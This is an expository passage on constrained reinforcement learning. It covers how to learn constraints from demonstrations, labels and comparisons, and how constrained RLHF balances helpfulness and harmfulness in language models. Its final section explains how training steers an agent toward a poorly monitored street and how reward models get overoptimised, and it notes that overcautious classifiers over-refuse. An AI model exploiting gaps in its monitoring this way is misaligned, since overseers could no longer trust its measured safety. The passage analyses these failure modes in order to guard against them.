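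$$P(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N\,|\,C)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau\text{ allowed by }C}e^{\beta R(\tau)},$$

as long as $C$ forbids none of them. The numerators don't depend on $C$, so the best $C$ is the one that makes $Z(C)$ smallest. It forbids the trajectories that the expert would otherwise have been most likely to choose.

The table shows this for the rider at $\beta=1$.

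| Forbidden routes | Probability that she takes the side route on a given trip |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Slow | 1.8% |
| Fast | 88% |
| Slow and fast | 100% |

Forbidding the fast route explains almost all of the expert's behavior. But the best fit also forbids the slow route, and in general it forbids everything the expert never did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one constraint at a time and stopping when the next one improves the fit, measured by KL divergence, by less than a chosen amount. For the rider, forbidding the fast route improves the fit by 3.9, and then forbidding the slow route improves it by only 0.13.

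With the stopping value of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, the algorithm would also wrongly forbid the slow route. At $\beta=2$ the second improvement is only 0.018, so the algorithm would stop before forbidding it. Whether the algorithm forbids the slow route therefore depends on how often we assume the rider makes poor choices. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (2024)* describes a related remedy, a penalty on the size of the forbidden set.

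In a simulated grid world, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm recovered most of the constraints from 100 demonstrations. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and left, because agents heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move. Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle, but it also wrongly marked three other places as forbidden.

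### Forbidden or just unrewarding

The argument about the rider works only if the designer knows her reward. Suppose she pays a toll of 5 on the fast route and the designer doesn't know about the toll. The route is then worth 5 to her, less than the side route, so she would avoid it without any rule. An algorithm that assumes the route is worth 10 would still forbid it, and a robot that pays no toll would needlessly lose the extra reward.

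Underestimating a reward is more dangerous than overestimating it. If the designer assumes that the fast route has a reward of 5 when it is 10, the low reward seems to explain why the rider avoids that route, and the algorithm may not learn that the route is forbidden.

Changing the reward can settle the question, but more trips under the same conditions won't. If the company offers 20 for a fast trip and the rider still refuses, the toll can't be the reason. Another option is to learn the reward where the constraint is absent. Scobee and Sastry did this by first recording people who crossed the same floor without the obstacle.

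### Learning constraints with neural networks

Scobee and Sastry's algorithm checks states and actions one by one and needs to know the transition probabilities, so it doesn't scale to a walking robot. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of constraints with a neural network $\zeta(s,a)$ that outputs a number near 1 for allowed actions and near 0 for forbidden ones. Training alternates between two steps:

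1. Train a policy to maximise the known reward while avoiding actions with a low $\zeta$, using an adjustable multiplier.
2. Raise $\zeta$ for what the expert did and lower it for what this policy did.

Actions that the expert and the policy take equally often cancel out, so $\zeta$ falls mainly where the policy earns reward that the expert passed up. An extra term keeps $\zeta$ close to 1 elsewhere, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

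In one test, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track and earned a reward of 3 each time it drove onto a marked tile. An agent trained on this reward alone moved back and forth on one tile. When constraints learned from an expert who drove laps were added, the agent drove laps as intended. The method also matched the expert on two simulated robots that had to stay out of part of the space behind them.

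### Is a separate constraint necessary?

The multiplier in this procedure may be unnecessary. The policy maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times a learned cost, and if the cost can be any non-negative function, then $\lambda$ times that cost is also a non-negative function. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can achieve the same result if it keeps the known reward fixed and learns only a penalty to subtract from it.

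Anwar and colleagues tested something close to this. One of their baselines, adapted from a standard imitation method, added $\log\zeta$ to the known reward. It matched their own method on the original tasks. They then reused the constraints learned on a four-legged robot for two other agents, a simple moving point with a different reward and a copy of the robot with two legs disabled. Only their method reached expert-level performance on these new agents. The baseline never broke the constraints, but it earned less reward than an agent that ignored them, probably because it had forbidden too much.

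These tests involved only hard constraints, which the expert never breaks. When the constraint limits an average, a penalty also has the weakness that its right size changes with the reward, as in the example of the courier's pay rise.

### Experts who follow an average limit

Both methods can fail on the courier's original problem. An expert who follows the limit of 0.3 near-misses takes the fast route on 30% of trips and the slow route on the rest. The demonstrations include both routes, so neither can be in the forbidden set. The algorithm finds no constraint that affects the choice of route, and the robot it trains takes the fast route every time.

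To learn from this expert, the algorithm has to infer a cost for each route. Suppose it knows that the limit is 0.3 and that the slow route costs nothing. The expert reaches the limit by taking the fast route on 30% of trips, so the fast route must cost 1. The expert never takes the side route, so that route must cost at least 1/3. At any lower cost, it would give more reward per unit of cost than the fast route, and the expert would have used it. The true cost of the side route is 0.5, but the demonstrations fit any value from 1/3 upwards.

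As long as the fast route is open, all these values lead to the same best reward of 5.8. If the fast route closes, they don't agree:

| Learned cost of the side route | Trips on the side route | True near-misses per trip | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 90% | 0.45 | 5.8 |
| 1/2 (correct) | 60% | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.15 | 4.6 |

A cost function that explains the expert perfectly can therefore break the limit after a change in the environment.

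### Safe sets without a known reward

If the experts' rewards are unknown too, the builder can still use the fact that the experts were safe. Any mixture of policies that each meet a limit also meets that limit. CoCoRL (Lindner et al., 2024) uses demonstrations to build a convex set of safe policies. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) note that CoCoRL offers safety guarantees and can transfer to new tasks.

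Suppose one rider always takes the slow route, and another, who is paid differently, takes the side route on 60% of trips and the slow route on the rest. Both stay within the limit of 0.3 near-misses. A robot restricted to mixing their policies can earn at most 5.2. If a third rider takes the fast route on 30% of trips and the slow route on the rest, mixtures of the three riders' policies include every policy within the limit, and the robot can earn 5.8. Without the third rider, the robot is safe but earns less, because it can't tell a forbidden policy from a safe one that nobody demonstrated.

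### A test with human demonstrations

Papadopoulos and Vouros's SafeQIL trains a classifier to recognise states that resemble the demonstrated ones, rather than inferring constraints. The agent learns from the task reward in familiar states. In unfamiliar states it receives a penalty that grows with the unfamiliarity, and the method pushes the state's estimated value down towards that of a nearby demonstrated state.

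They recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained every method three times. The table gives average reward, then average cost. VICRL is an earlier method that learns a probability distribution over constraints.

| Task | Human | SafeQIL | VICRL | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 11.4; 0 | 5.3; 34 | 21.9; 63 | 27.5; 49 |
| PointCircle2 | 24.3; 0 | 27.1; 29 | 26.3; 5 | 58.8; 392 |
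| CarButton1 | 14.1; 0 | −3.8; 70 | −14.1; 35 | 19.5; 299 |
| CarPush2 | 7.5; 0 | −0.6; 57 | −9.1; 56 | 1.5; 245 |

SafeQIL always had a lower cost than the unconstrained agent, by 30% to 92%. But it never came near the human's cost of 0, and on three tasks it earned less reward than the human. Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently lowers cost compared with methods that infer constraints. However, VICRL had a lower average cost on three of the four tasks, although the difference on CarPush2 was negligible.

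When the number of demonstrations was increased to 80, 160 and 320 on two tasks, most methods became less safe or earned less reward. The proposed explanation is that the human's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so similar states came with conflicting actions. If that is right, a builder should check demonstrations for consistency before collecting more.

### Learning from labels and comparisons

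Judging a trip is often easier than demonstrating one. The simplest judgment is a label, safe or unsafe, but a label for a whole episode doesn't identify which steps made it unsafe. Suppose a judge labels a courier robot's day unsafe if it has more than three near-misses. If the robot has a 30% chance of taking the fast route on each of its ten daily trips, an unsafe day contains on average about 4.6 fast trips and 5.4 slow ones. A learner that treated every trip on an unsafe day as unsafe would mostly be penalizing harmless trips.

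Judges can also compare two episodes and pick the safer one. Li and colleagues combine comparisons with labels to learn both the cost function and the limit:

1. Collect pairs of episodes. For each pair, a judge picks the safer episode and labels each one safe or unsafe.
2. Train a cost model so that its total costs $\hat C$ predict the choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that a judge prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is $\sigma(\hat C(\tau_2)-\hat C(\tau_1))$, where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$.
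3. Use the labels to place the limit. A label works like a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit, whose learned cost is set to 0. The probability of the label "safe" is then $\sigma(-\hat C(\tau))$.
4. Push the costs of unsafe episodes further up by using $\sigma(\hat C(\tau)-\delta)$ as the probability of the label "unsafe". The gap $\delta$ is called the dead zone.
5. Encourage the model to spread out its cost estimates, which gives the policy a clearer signal.
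6. Train the policy with an adjustable multiplier, keeping the expected learned cost at or below 0. Now and then, label some new episodes, update the cost model, and adjust $\delta$ so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

The labels in step 3 are essential because comparisons depend only on differences in cost. Adding 100 to the cost of every episode wouldn't change any of the predicted choices, so comparisons alone can't determine the limit.

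The dead zone addresses a different problem: a cost model can label every day correctly and still underestimate the average cost. Suppose the courier's limit is 3 near-misses a day, and a robot has 2 on 80% of days and 10 on the rest, for an average of 3.6. A cost model that gives the quiet days −1 and the bad days +1 ranks and labels every day correctly, but its average is −0.6, so training would accept the policy. If the model gives the bad days +5 instead, the average becomes +0.2 and training rejects the policy.

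If the bad days had only 4 near-misses, the true average would be 2.4, and a cost of 5 would reject a safe policy. When a judge always picks the safer day, the choices rank the days but don't show how much worse one is than another. The right $\delta$ therefore depends on how bad the unsafe episodes usually are.

### How well the preference method worked

Li and colleagues tested the method, PbCRL, on six Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They compared it with the same kind of training using the true cost function, a plain Bradley–Terry cost model, and RLSF, an earlier method that learns a 0-or-1 cost. The table gives the return, then the true cost, for the three navigation tasks, averaged over five runs.

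| Task and cost limit | True cost function | PbCRL | Plain Bradley–Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 23.5; 20.7 | 23.4; 18.5 | 24.3; 27.0 | 5.8; 8.2 |
| Push, 35 | 4.8; 36.2 | 3.2; 34.9 | 4.1; 41.9 | 1.1; 20.1 |
| Button, 40 | 9.0; 38.3 | 8.7; 37.5 | 9.0; 50.8 | −2.0; 4.3 |

PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on all six tasks and on two simulated driving tasks. The plain model exceeded the limit on every navigation task. RLSF was far too cautious, estimating a cost of about 90 on Goal for a policy whose true cost was 8.

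However, a program simulated the judges, computing all 20,000 answers per task from the true cost without error. A person would need about 167 hours to give that many answers at 30 seconds each. The episodes for the first 18,000 answers came from an agent trained with the true cost function, which a builder who needs this method wouldn't have. The size of the dead zone also mattered, with a value of 1 working best and 2 making the policy overcautious. Li and colleagues used human judgments only in a preliminary test on a language model, an application that the next section covers.

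### Checking a learned cost function

Predicting the labels of held-out trips accurately isn't enough to show that a cost model is reliable. On Button, the plain Bradley–Terry model predicted labels more accurately than PbCRL (82% versus 80%), but the policy trained on it exceeded the cost limit by more than a quarter. The builder should also compare the average cost the model predicts with a direct measurement on the same trips, especially those with the worst outcomes. The held-out trips should include some from the newly trained policy, because training favours behaviour whose cost the model underestimates.

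Another check is to change the reward or the environment and retrain. In the courier example, closing the fast route shows that the side route's cost is too low. Anwar and colleagues' transfer test exposed the opposite error, cost functions that forbid too much. The baselines had no violations, so the builder has to look at reward as well as cost to notice this error.

Finally, an expert can review what the cost function forbids. The builder can list the forbidden actions, starting with those whose prohibition reduces reward the most, and ask about each one. For the rider, the list might contain both the fast and the slow route, and she would cross off the slow one. The builder should also ask about actions that the cost function allows but nobody demonstrated. The rider's answer to "Would you take the slow route if it paid 8?" would settle whether she objects to that route, which a thousand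 side trips can't.

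## Helpfulness and harmlessness in language model training

Developers can treat a language model as a policy. The prompt is the state, the complete answer is the action, and the episode ends after one answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before RLHF.

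A single reward model has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which sometimes conflict. A model that refuses every request is harmless but useless, and one that follows every instruction will sometimes help people do damage. Constrained methods treat helpfulness as the reward and harmfulness as the cost.

### How Safe RLHF works

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought the constrained formalism to RLHF, as far as they knew for the first time. Their method has five steps:

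1. Collect separate judgments. Crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe, and "safe" means no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to commit a crime, a detailed answer wins the first ranking and a refusal wins the second.
2. Train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the Bradley–Terry model.
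3. Train a cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels.
4. Train the language model to maximise average reward while its average cost stays within a limit $d$.
5. Adjust a multiplier $\lambda$ during training.

The cost model is signed, which means that harmful answers should score above 0 and harmless ones below. Let $y_w$ be the more harmful answer in a pair and $y_l$ the other, and let $s$ be $+1$ for an answer labelled unsafe and $-1$ for one labelled safe. The training loss for the pair is

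$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big).$$

The first term fits the ranking. The other two set the position of zero by using an imaginary example exactly at the limit, as the preference method in the previous section did.

Dai and colleagues first wrote the requirement as $C\le0$ for every answer to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average. Their rule for the multiplier is

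$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C-d).$$

Updating $\lambda$ through its logarithm keeps it above zero, but makes it change slowly when it is small. For small steps, the change in $\lambda$ is about $\alpha\lambda^2$ times the excess cost, so a multiplier of 0.1 rises 100 times more slowly than a multiplier of 1.

Asking crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and safety separately made their labels more consistent. They agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% of single overall preferences. *BeaverTails* (2023), the dataset paper behind this annotation scheme, also found no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and its safety label.

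### What Safe RLHF achieved in 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran the whole procedure for three rounds, with cost limits of 0, −3 and −3. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. Crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. The test set included prompts written for the 14 harm categories and prompts from the attacks, so neither figure is the rate of harmful answers in ordinary conversation.

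They also computed Elo scores, which turn pairwise comparisons into ratings. With human judges, the final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which means it would win about 89% and 80% of comparisons with Alpaca. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268.

Dai and colleagues also replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight, testing seven values from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than Safe RLHF. This shows that a good weight is hard to guess. In principle, though, a weight fixed at the value where the multiplier settles would do equally well, because the penalty for leaving the reference model gives each weight exactly one best policy.

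### What an average hides

Suppose a model gives nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8. The average cost is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of 0 even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. Signed costs make this easy because answers below the limit offset harmful ones. Lowering the limit doesn't remove the problem, since nine answers at −5 and one at +15 average −3, the limit that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds.

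The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose 95% of prompts are ordinary and get answers with a cost of −2, while 5% are dangerous and always get harmful answers with a cost of +8. The average is −1.5. If 30% of users' prompts are dangerous after deployment, the average rises to +1 even though the model has not changed. The courier had the same problem when road works became more or less common.

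Several later methods, including HC-RLHF, RAD and LARA (discussed below), drop the safety labels and train the cost model on rankings alone. As the previous section explained, rankings don't determine where zero lies on the cost scale. Judges also compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own zero point, and the average cost over prompts may combine costs measured from different zero points. A network that generalises well may keep them roughly aligned, but the loss doesn't require it.

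### Confidence bounds and limits on the tail

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* presents HC-RLHF, which applies the Seldonian procedure from offline learning and tests the average cost on held-out prompts. During training, HC-RLHF limits the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which leaves a margin for that test.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a tolerated failure rate of 10%, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the trials show that the pessimistic training works but not whether the test rejects unsafe models. In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 test prompts. It preferred HC-RLHF's answers 55% of the time for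 helpfulness and 46% for harmlessness, and Safe RLHF's 30% and 29% of the time. The rest were ties.

The confidence bound still applies to the average cost. The costs in the nine-to-one example have a standard deviation of 2.7. With 1,000 test answers and a tolerance of 10%, the upper bound is about +0.01, so the model narrowly fails. With 4,000 answers, the bound is −0.05, so the model passes even though a tenth of its answers are still harmful.

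Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, limit the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, compares the new model with the reference model at every quantile. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of answers do not exceed, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa.$$

The weights $w$ determine which part of the distribution counts, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Equal weights are not enough to protect the tail, because the formula counts improvements and ignores deterioration. Suppose half the reference model's answers have cost −4 and half have cost +4, while nine in ten of the new model's answers have cost −1 and the rest have cost +8. The improvement is 2, although the cost of the worst tenth of answers rose from +4 to +8. If the weights cover only the worst tenth, as for CVaR,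 the improvement is 0 and the constraint fails.

The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter model and three training runs per setting. The cost model used in training also estimated the share of safe answers. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, which were not used in training.

| Method | Safe answers | HarmBench comparisons won against Safe RLHF | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
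| Reference model | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

Chittepu and colleagues describe the gain in safe answers as consistent across weightings, but the equal-weight and single-quantile versions did no better than Safe RLHF. The versions that emphasise the tail did better by three or four percentage points. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which its constraint is meant to limit. It also scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model.

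### A fixed penalty and an unsigned cost

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove both the multiplier and the signed cost. Like P3O, their method subtracts a fixed weight times the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. For the courier, the bound gives a weight of 1,000 for an excess of 0.01 near-misses, although any weight above 6 is enough, as with P3O. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and don't compute the bound, so the theorem doesn't certify the models they trained.

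They object to signed cost models because the rankings outnumber the safety labels. Five answers to a prompt give ten pairs to rank but only five safety labels, and the imbalance grows with more answers. Even if all five answers are safe, the rankings raise the cost of the least safe one, which can end above 0 and so mark it as unsafe. They also found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to words such as "dangerous" in answers that refused a harmful request.

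Their replacement is a classifier that outputs a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (unsafe). Harmless answers can't score below 0, so they can't offset harmful ones. The nine-to-one example now averages about 0.1, and a limit of 0.05 rejects it. However, a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one may both score near 1. The classifier also treats any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user wants it for, which will make some models overcautious.

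Pandit and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons. By contrast, Dai and colleagues had found that using a safety classifier's output as the cost reduced harm much less than their signed model did. The two studies' classifiers were trained on different data, and nobody seems to have compared them under the same conditions.

### A limit on the reward itself

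Constraints can also guard against overoptimisation, in which a language model keeps raising its reward model's score after people have stopped finding its answers better. This happens often. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2023) studies rewards made up of several component scores. For each component, it estimates the score beyond which further increases go with worse answers, and it uses adjustable multipliers to keep the model from exceeding that score. Finding these points requires an independent measure of quality, and they may shift when the components interact.

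### Training directly on preferences

Safe RLHF keeps a reward model, a cost model and the language model in memory. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by using a fact about the penalty for leaving the reference model. With penalty strength $\beta$, the best policy is $\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

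The constant cancels when people compare two answers to the same prompt. DPO therefore puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry model and adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

With a cost limit, the score to maximise is $r-\lambda c$, and nobody has collected comparisons based on that combination. Researchers have found several ways round this:

- Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, use trained reward and cost models to generate new comparisons that follow the combined score. This saves the reinforcement learning but not the extra models.
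- SafeDPO changes the data. According to *BSO* (2026), it swaps the two answers in any pair where people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, and adds a margin to pairs with one answer of each kind. It needs only the binary safety labels that *Suan* (2026) describes, and trains one model. Within such a pair safety always comes first, however helpful the unsafe answer is, so the method has no numerical limit to set.
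- SACPO trains for helpfulness and then trains the resulting model for safety, but needs to know the multiplier beforehand.
- Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also train in two stages, but repeat the second with an adjusted multiplier.

The method of Du and colleagues looks complicated because it expresses the cost through the helpful model, the new model and the reference model. The reference model cancels, however. If $\pi_r$ is the model trained for helpfulness, the probability that judges find $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$ becomes

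$$\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_r(y_1|x)}{\pi(y_1|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_r(y_2|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)}\Big]\Big).$$

This is ordinary DPO with the safer answer as the preferred response, the helpful model as the reference and a penalty strength of $\beta/\lambda$. A larger multiplier $\lambda$ weakens the penalty for departing from the helpful model.

In the courier example, the order of the stages does no harm if each stage is exact. Suppose the reference policy takes all three routes equally often and $\beta$ is 1. After training for reward alone, the robot takes the fast route on 98% of trips. Training for safety with $\lambda=7$ then lowers that share to 23% and puts 14% of trips on the side route. Training on both signals at once gives the same policy. In a real model, the first stage may make some safe answers so rare that the second stage can't recover them.

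Du and colleagues report that their method outperforms SafeDPO and SACPO on two public datasets and performs similarly to a variant of SACPO that lacks theoretical guarantees. Their theorems bound the lost reward and excess cost of the policy the method returns.

Methods that keep adjusting the multiplier can also oscillate. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) use an algorithm that first predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading, then updates each one using the predicted value of the other.

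In the simplest game of this kind, where one player maximises $xy$ and the other minimises it, ordinary updates with a step size of 0.1 spiral outwards and end up about 145 times farther from the solution after 1,000 steps. With the prediction, the distance shrinks to about 0.6% of its original value. Unlike this game, language model training penalises leaving a reference policy. Such a penalty already damped the courier's oscillation at small step sizes, so the benefit in practice may be smaller. Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the optimum for exact policies, but for neural networks they prove only that it comes within a distance that depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent.

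### Choosing the trade-off after training

A company that changes its cost limit would have to train again under all of these methods. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged and apply the multiplier when it generates answers. Their method, LARA, has three steps:

1. Sample several answers from the unchanged model for each prompt in a small calibration set, and score their reward and cost.
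2. Find the multiplier at which the ideal penalised policy would just meet the limit. Expected cost never rises as the multiplier grows, so a binary search is enough.
3. For each new prompt, sample $N$ answers and return the one with the highest reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the search gave a multiplier of 0.6. Smaller values broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to separate reward and cost models, but Safe RLHF had the best trade-off of all the methods. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its ratings hardly changed with the multiplier. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the reward and cost models, so both of its ratings seem to measure general quality.

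Picking the best of $N$ answers isn't the same as sampling from the ideal policy. In the courier example, with $\beta=1$, a limit of 0.3 near-misses per trip, and a reference policy that takes each route equally often, the calibrated multiplier is about 7. If the robot draws routes at random and takes the best one at that multiplier, it averages 0.39 near-misses per trip with two draws, 0.28 with three, and 0.19 with four. The builder should measure the cost of the answers users will get at the chosen $N$.

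Other methods offer a range of trade-offs without enforcing a limit on any objective. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), from Zhou and colleagues (2023), adapts DPO to weighted sums of objectives and trains one model for each set of weights. Rewarded soups, from Ramé and colleagues (2023), train one model for each reward from the same starting point and then average the models' parameters, so a user can choose the mix after training. For a courier policy with one parameter per route and a penalty for departing from an equal mix of routes, averaging the parameters gives exactly the same policy as training on the averaged rewards. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. With either method, someone still has to find out which mix is safe enough.

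### What developers document about their own training

Meta's report on Llama 2 (2023) describes training with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The model trains on the safety score if the prompt might elicit unsafe answers or the answer's safety score is below a threshold, and on the helpfulness score otherwise. Dai and colleagues group this approach with methods that need hand-set weights, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* lists it among those that use the safety model as a constraint.

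Like a constraint, the gate has a threshold, but it has no multiplier and applies to each answer separately, so harmless answers can't make up for a harmful one. If the courier robot were trained this way, with a safety score of 0 for any trip with a near-miss, the slow route would score 4, the side route 3 and the fast route 0. The robot would always take the slow route, even if its designer accepted 0.3 near-misses per trip.

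OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different approach, in which a language model checks whether short statements about each answer are true, such as that a refusal contains an apology or judges the user. The method adds a weighted sum of the results to the score from a reward model for helpfulness. Developers can change the rules without collecting new human comparisons, but the method is a penalty with fitted weights and sets no limit on harm.

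No recent report from a leading developer appears to describe training a released model with a cost limit and an adjustable multiplier. Developers publish little about how they combine rewards, so some may use such methods without saying so. The published experiments with constrained objectives come mostly from university groups and mostly use models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so they can't show whether the advantages of these objectives over hand-set weights persist in much larger models.

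## When the cost function is wrong

Every guarantee so far concerns the cost function the builder supplied. If that function is wrong, an agent can stay within its limit on every measure the builder checks and still do harm. The table shows four ways this can happen with the courier robot, whose limit is 0.3 near-misses per trip.

| What is wrong | Example | What the robot does | Cost the company sees | What happens on the street |
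|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed the harm | A shortcut through a park earns 9 and has no near-misses, but the robot crushes flower beds | Park on 70% of trips, fast route on 30% | 0.3 | Crushed flower beds on 70% of trips |
| The sensor misses some of the harm | It catches 40% of near-misses on the fast route | Fast route on 75% of trips, slow on 25% | 0.3 | 0.75 near-misses per trip |
| A learned cost errs where data are thin | A cost model trained on 990 slow trips and 10 fast ones predicts no near-misses anywhere | Fast route on every trip | 0 | 1 near-miss per trip |
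| The limit is wrong | People on the street would accept only 0.1 | Fast route on 30% of trips | 0.3 | Three times as many near-misses as people accept |

A wrong limit is the easiest of these four problems to correct. The company changes one number and retrains, and it knows in advance how much reward it will lose. At 6 in reward per near-miss, lowering the limit from 0.3 to 0.1 near-misses per trip reduces reward by 1.2 per trip. In the other three cases, someone first has to notice that the figures don't match what happens on the street.

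### A sensor that misses near-misses

In the second row, a fast trip appears to cause 0.4 near-misses, so the robot can take the fast route on 0.3/0.4 = 75% of trips before it reaches the limit. It earns 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 10 = 8.5, and its measured cost is 0.3, but its true cost is 0.75. Its training curves look better than those of a robot with a perfect sensor, which would earn 5.8 at the same measured cost.

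The multiplier is a weak clue that the sensor is imperfect. It settles where the slow and fast routes tie, which is now at 15 because 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 4. With a perfect sensor it would settle at 6. But a builder who knew only that the slow route was safe would have computed an upper bound of 20, so 15 would not look suspicious.

| Near-misses the sensor catches on the fast route | Trips on the fast route | Reward per trip | Reported cost | True cost |
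|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 5.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 80% | 37.5% | 6.25 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 60% | 50% | 7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 75% | 8.5 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 100% | 10 | 0.2 | 1 |

With the worst sensor, the robot appears to be comfortably below its limit.

Training also steers the robot towards the places where the sensor is worst. Suppose two fast streets are identical except that the sensor catches every near-miss on one and only 40% on the other. A builder who measures an average catch rate of 70% might lower the limit from 0.3 to 0.21 recorded near-misses per trip to compensate. The robot would then make all its fast trips on the badly monitored street and have 0.21/0.4 = 0.525 actual near-misses per trip.

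False alarms have the opposite effect. If the sensor reports a near-miss on 10% of slow trips that had none, the robot can take the fast route on only 22% of trips without exceeding the limit, and its reward falls to 5.33. If the false-alarm rate on slow trips is above 30%, no policy seems to meet the limit.

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests how false alarms affect a language model agent that infers safety rules from one-bit danger signals in five small grid worlds. In two of them, false-alarm rates of up to 50% did not hurt performance. In a third, where the agent has to avoid pushing boxes into places where it can't retrieve them, the score fell from 43 to 35 once the rate reached 10%. The agent reflected on several episodes together, which probably helped it discount isolated false alarms. The experiment used only three rounds of three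 episodes per setting and doesn't cover missed dangers, the more harmful error for the courier.

### Why a small average error isn't enough

When the builder learns the cost from data, occupancy measures show how far the total can be off. Let $c$ be the true cost and $\hat c$ the cost model. The difference between the true and predicted totals is

$$J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big(c(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big).$$

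The entries of $\rho_\pi$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the average size of the error, over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\big|J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, an average cost error of 0.01 per step can shift the discounted total by 1. An error of 0.025 can shift it by 2.5, which equals the entire discounted limit if that limit allows unsafe behaviour on about 2.5% of steps.

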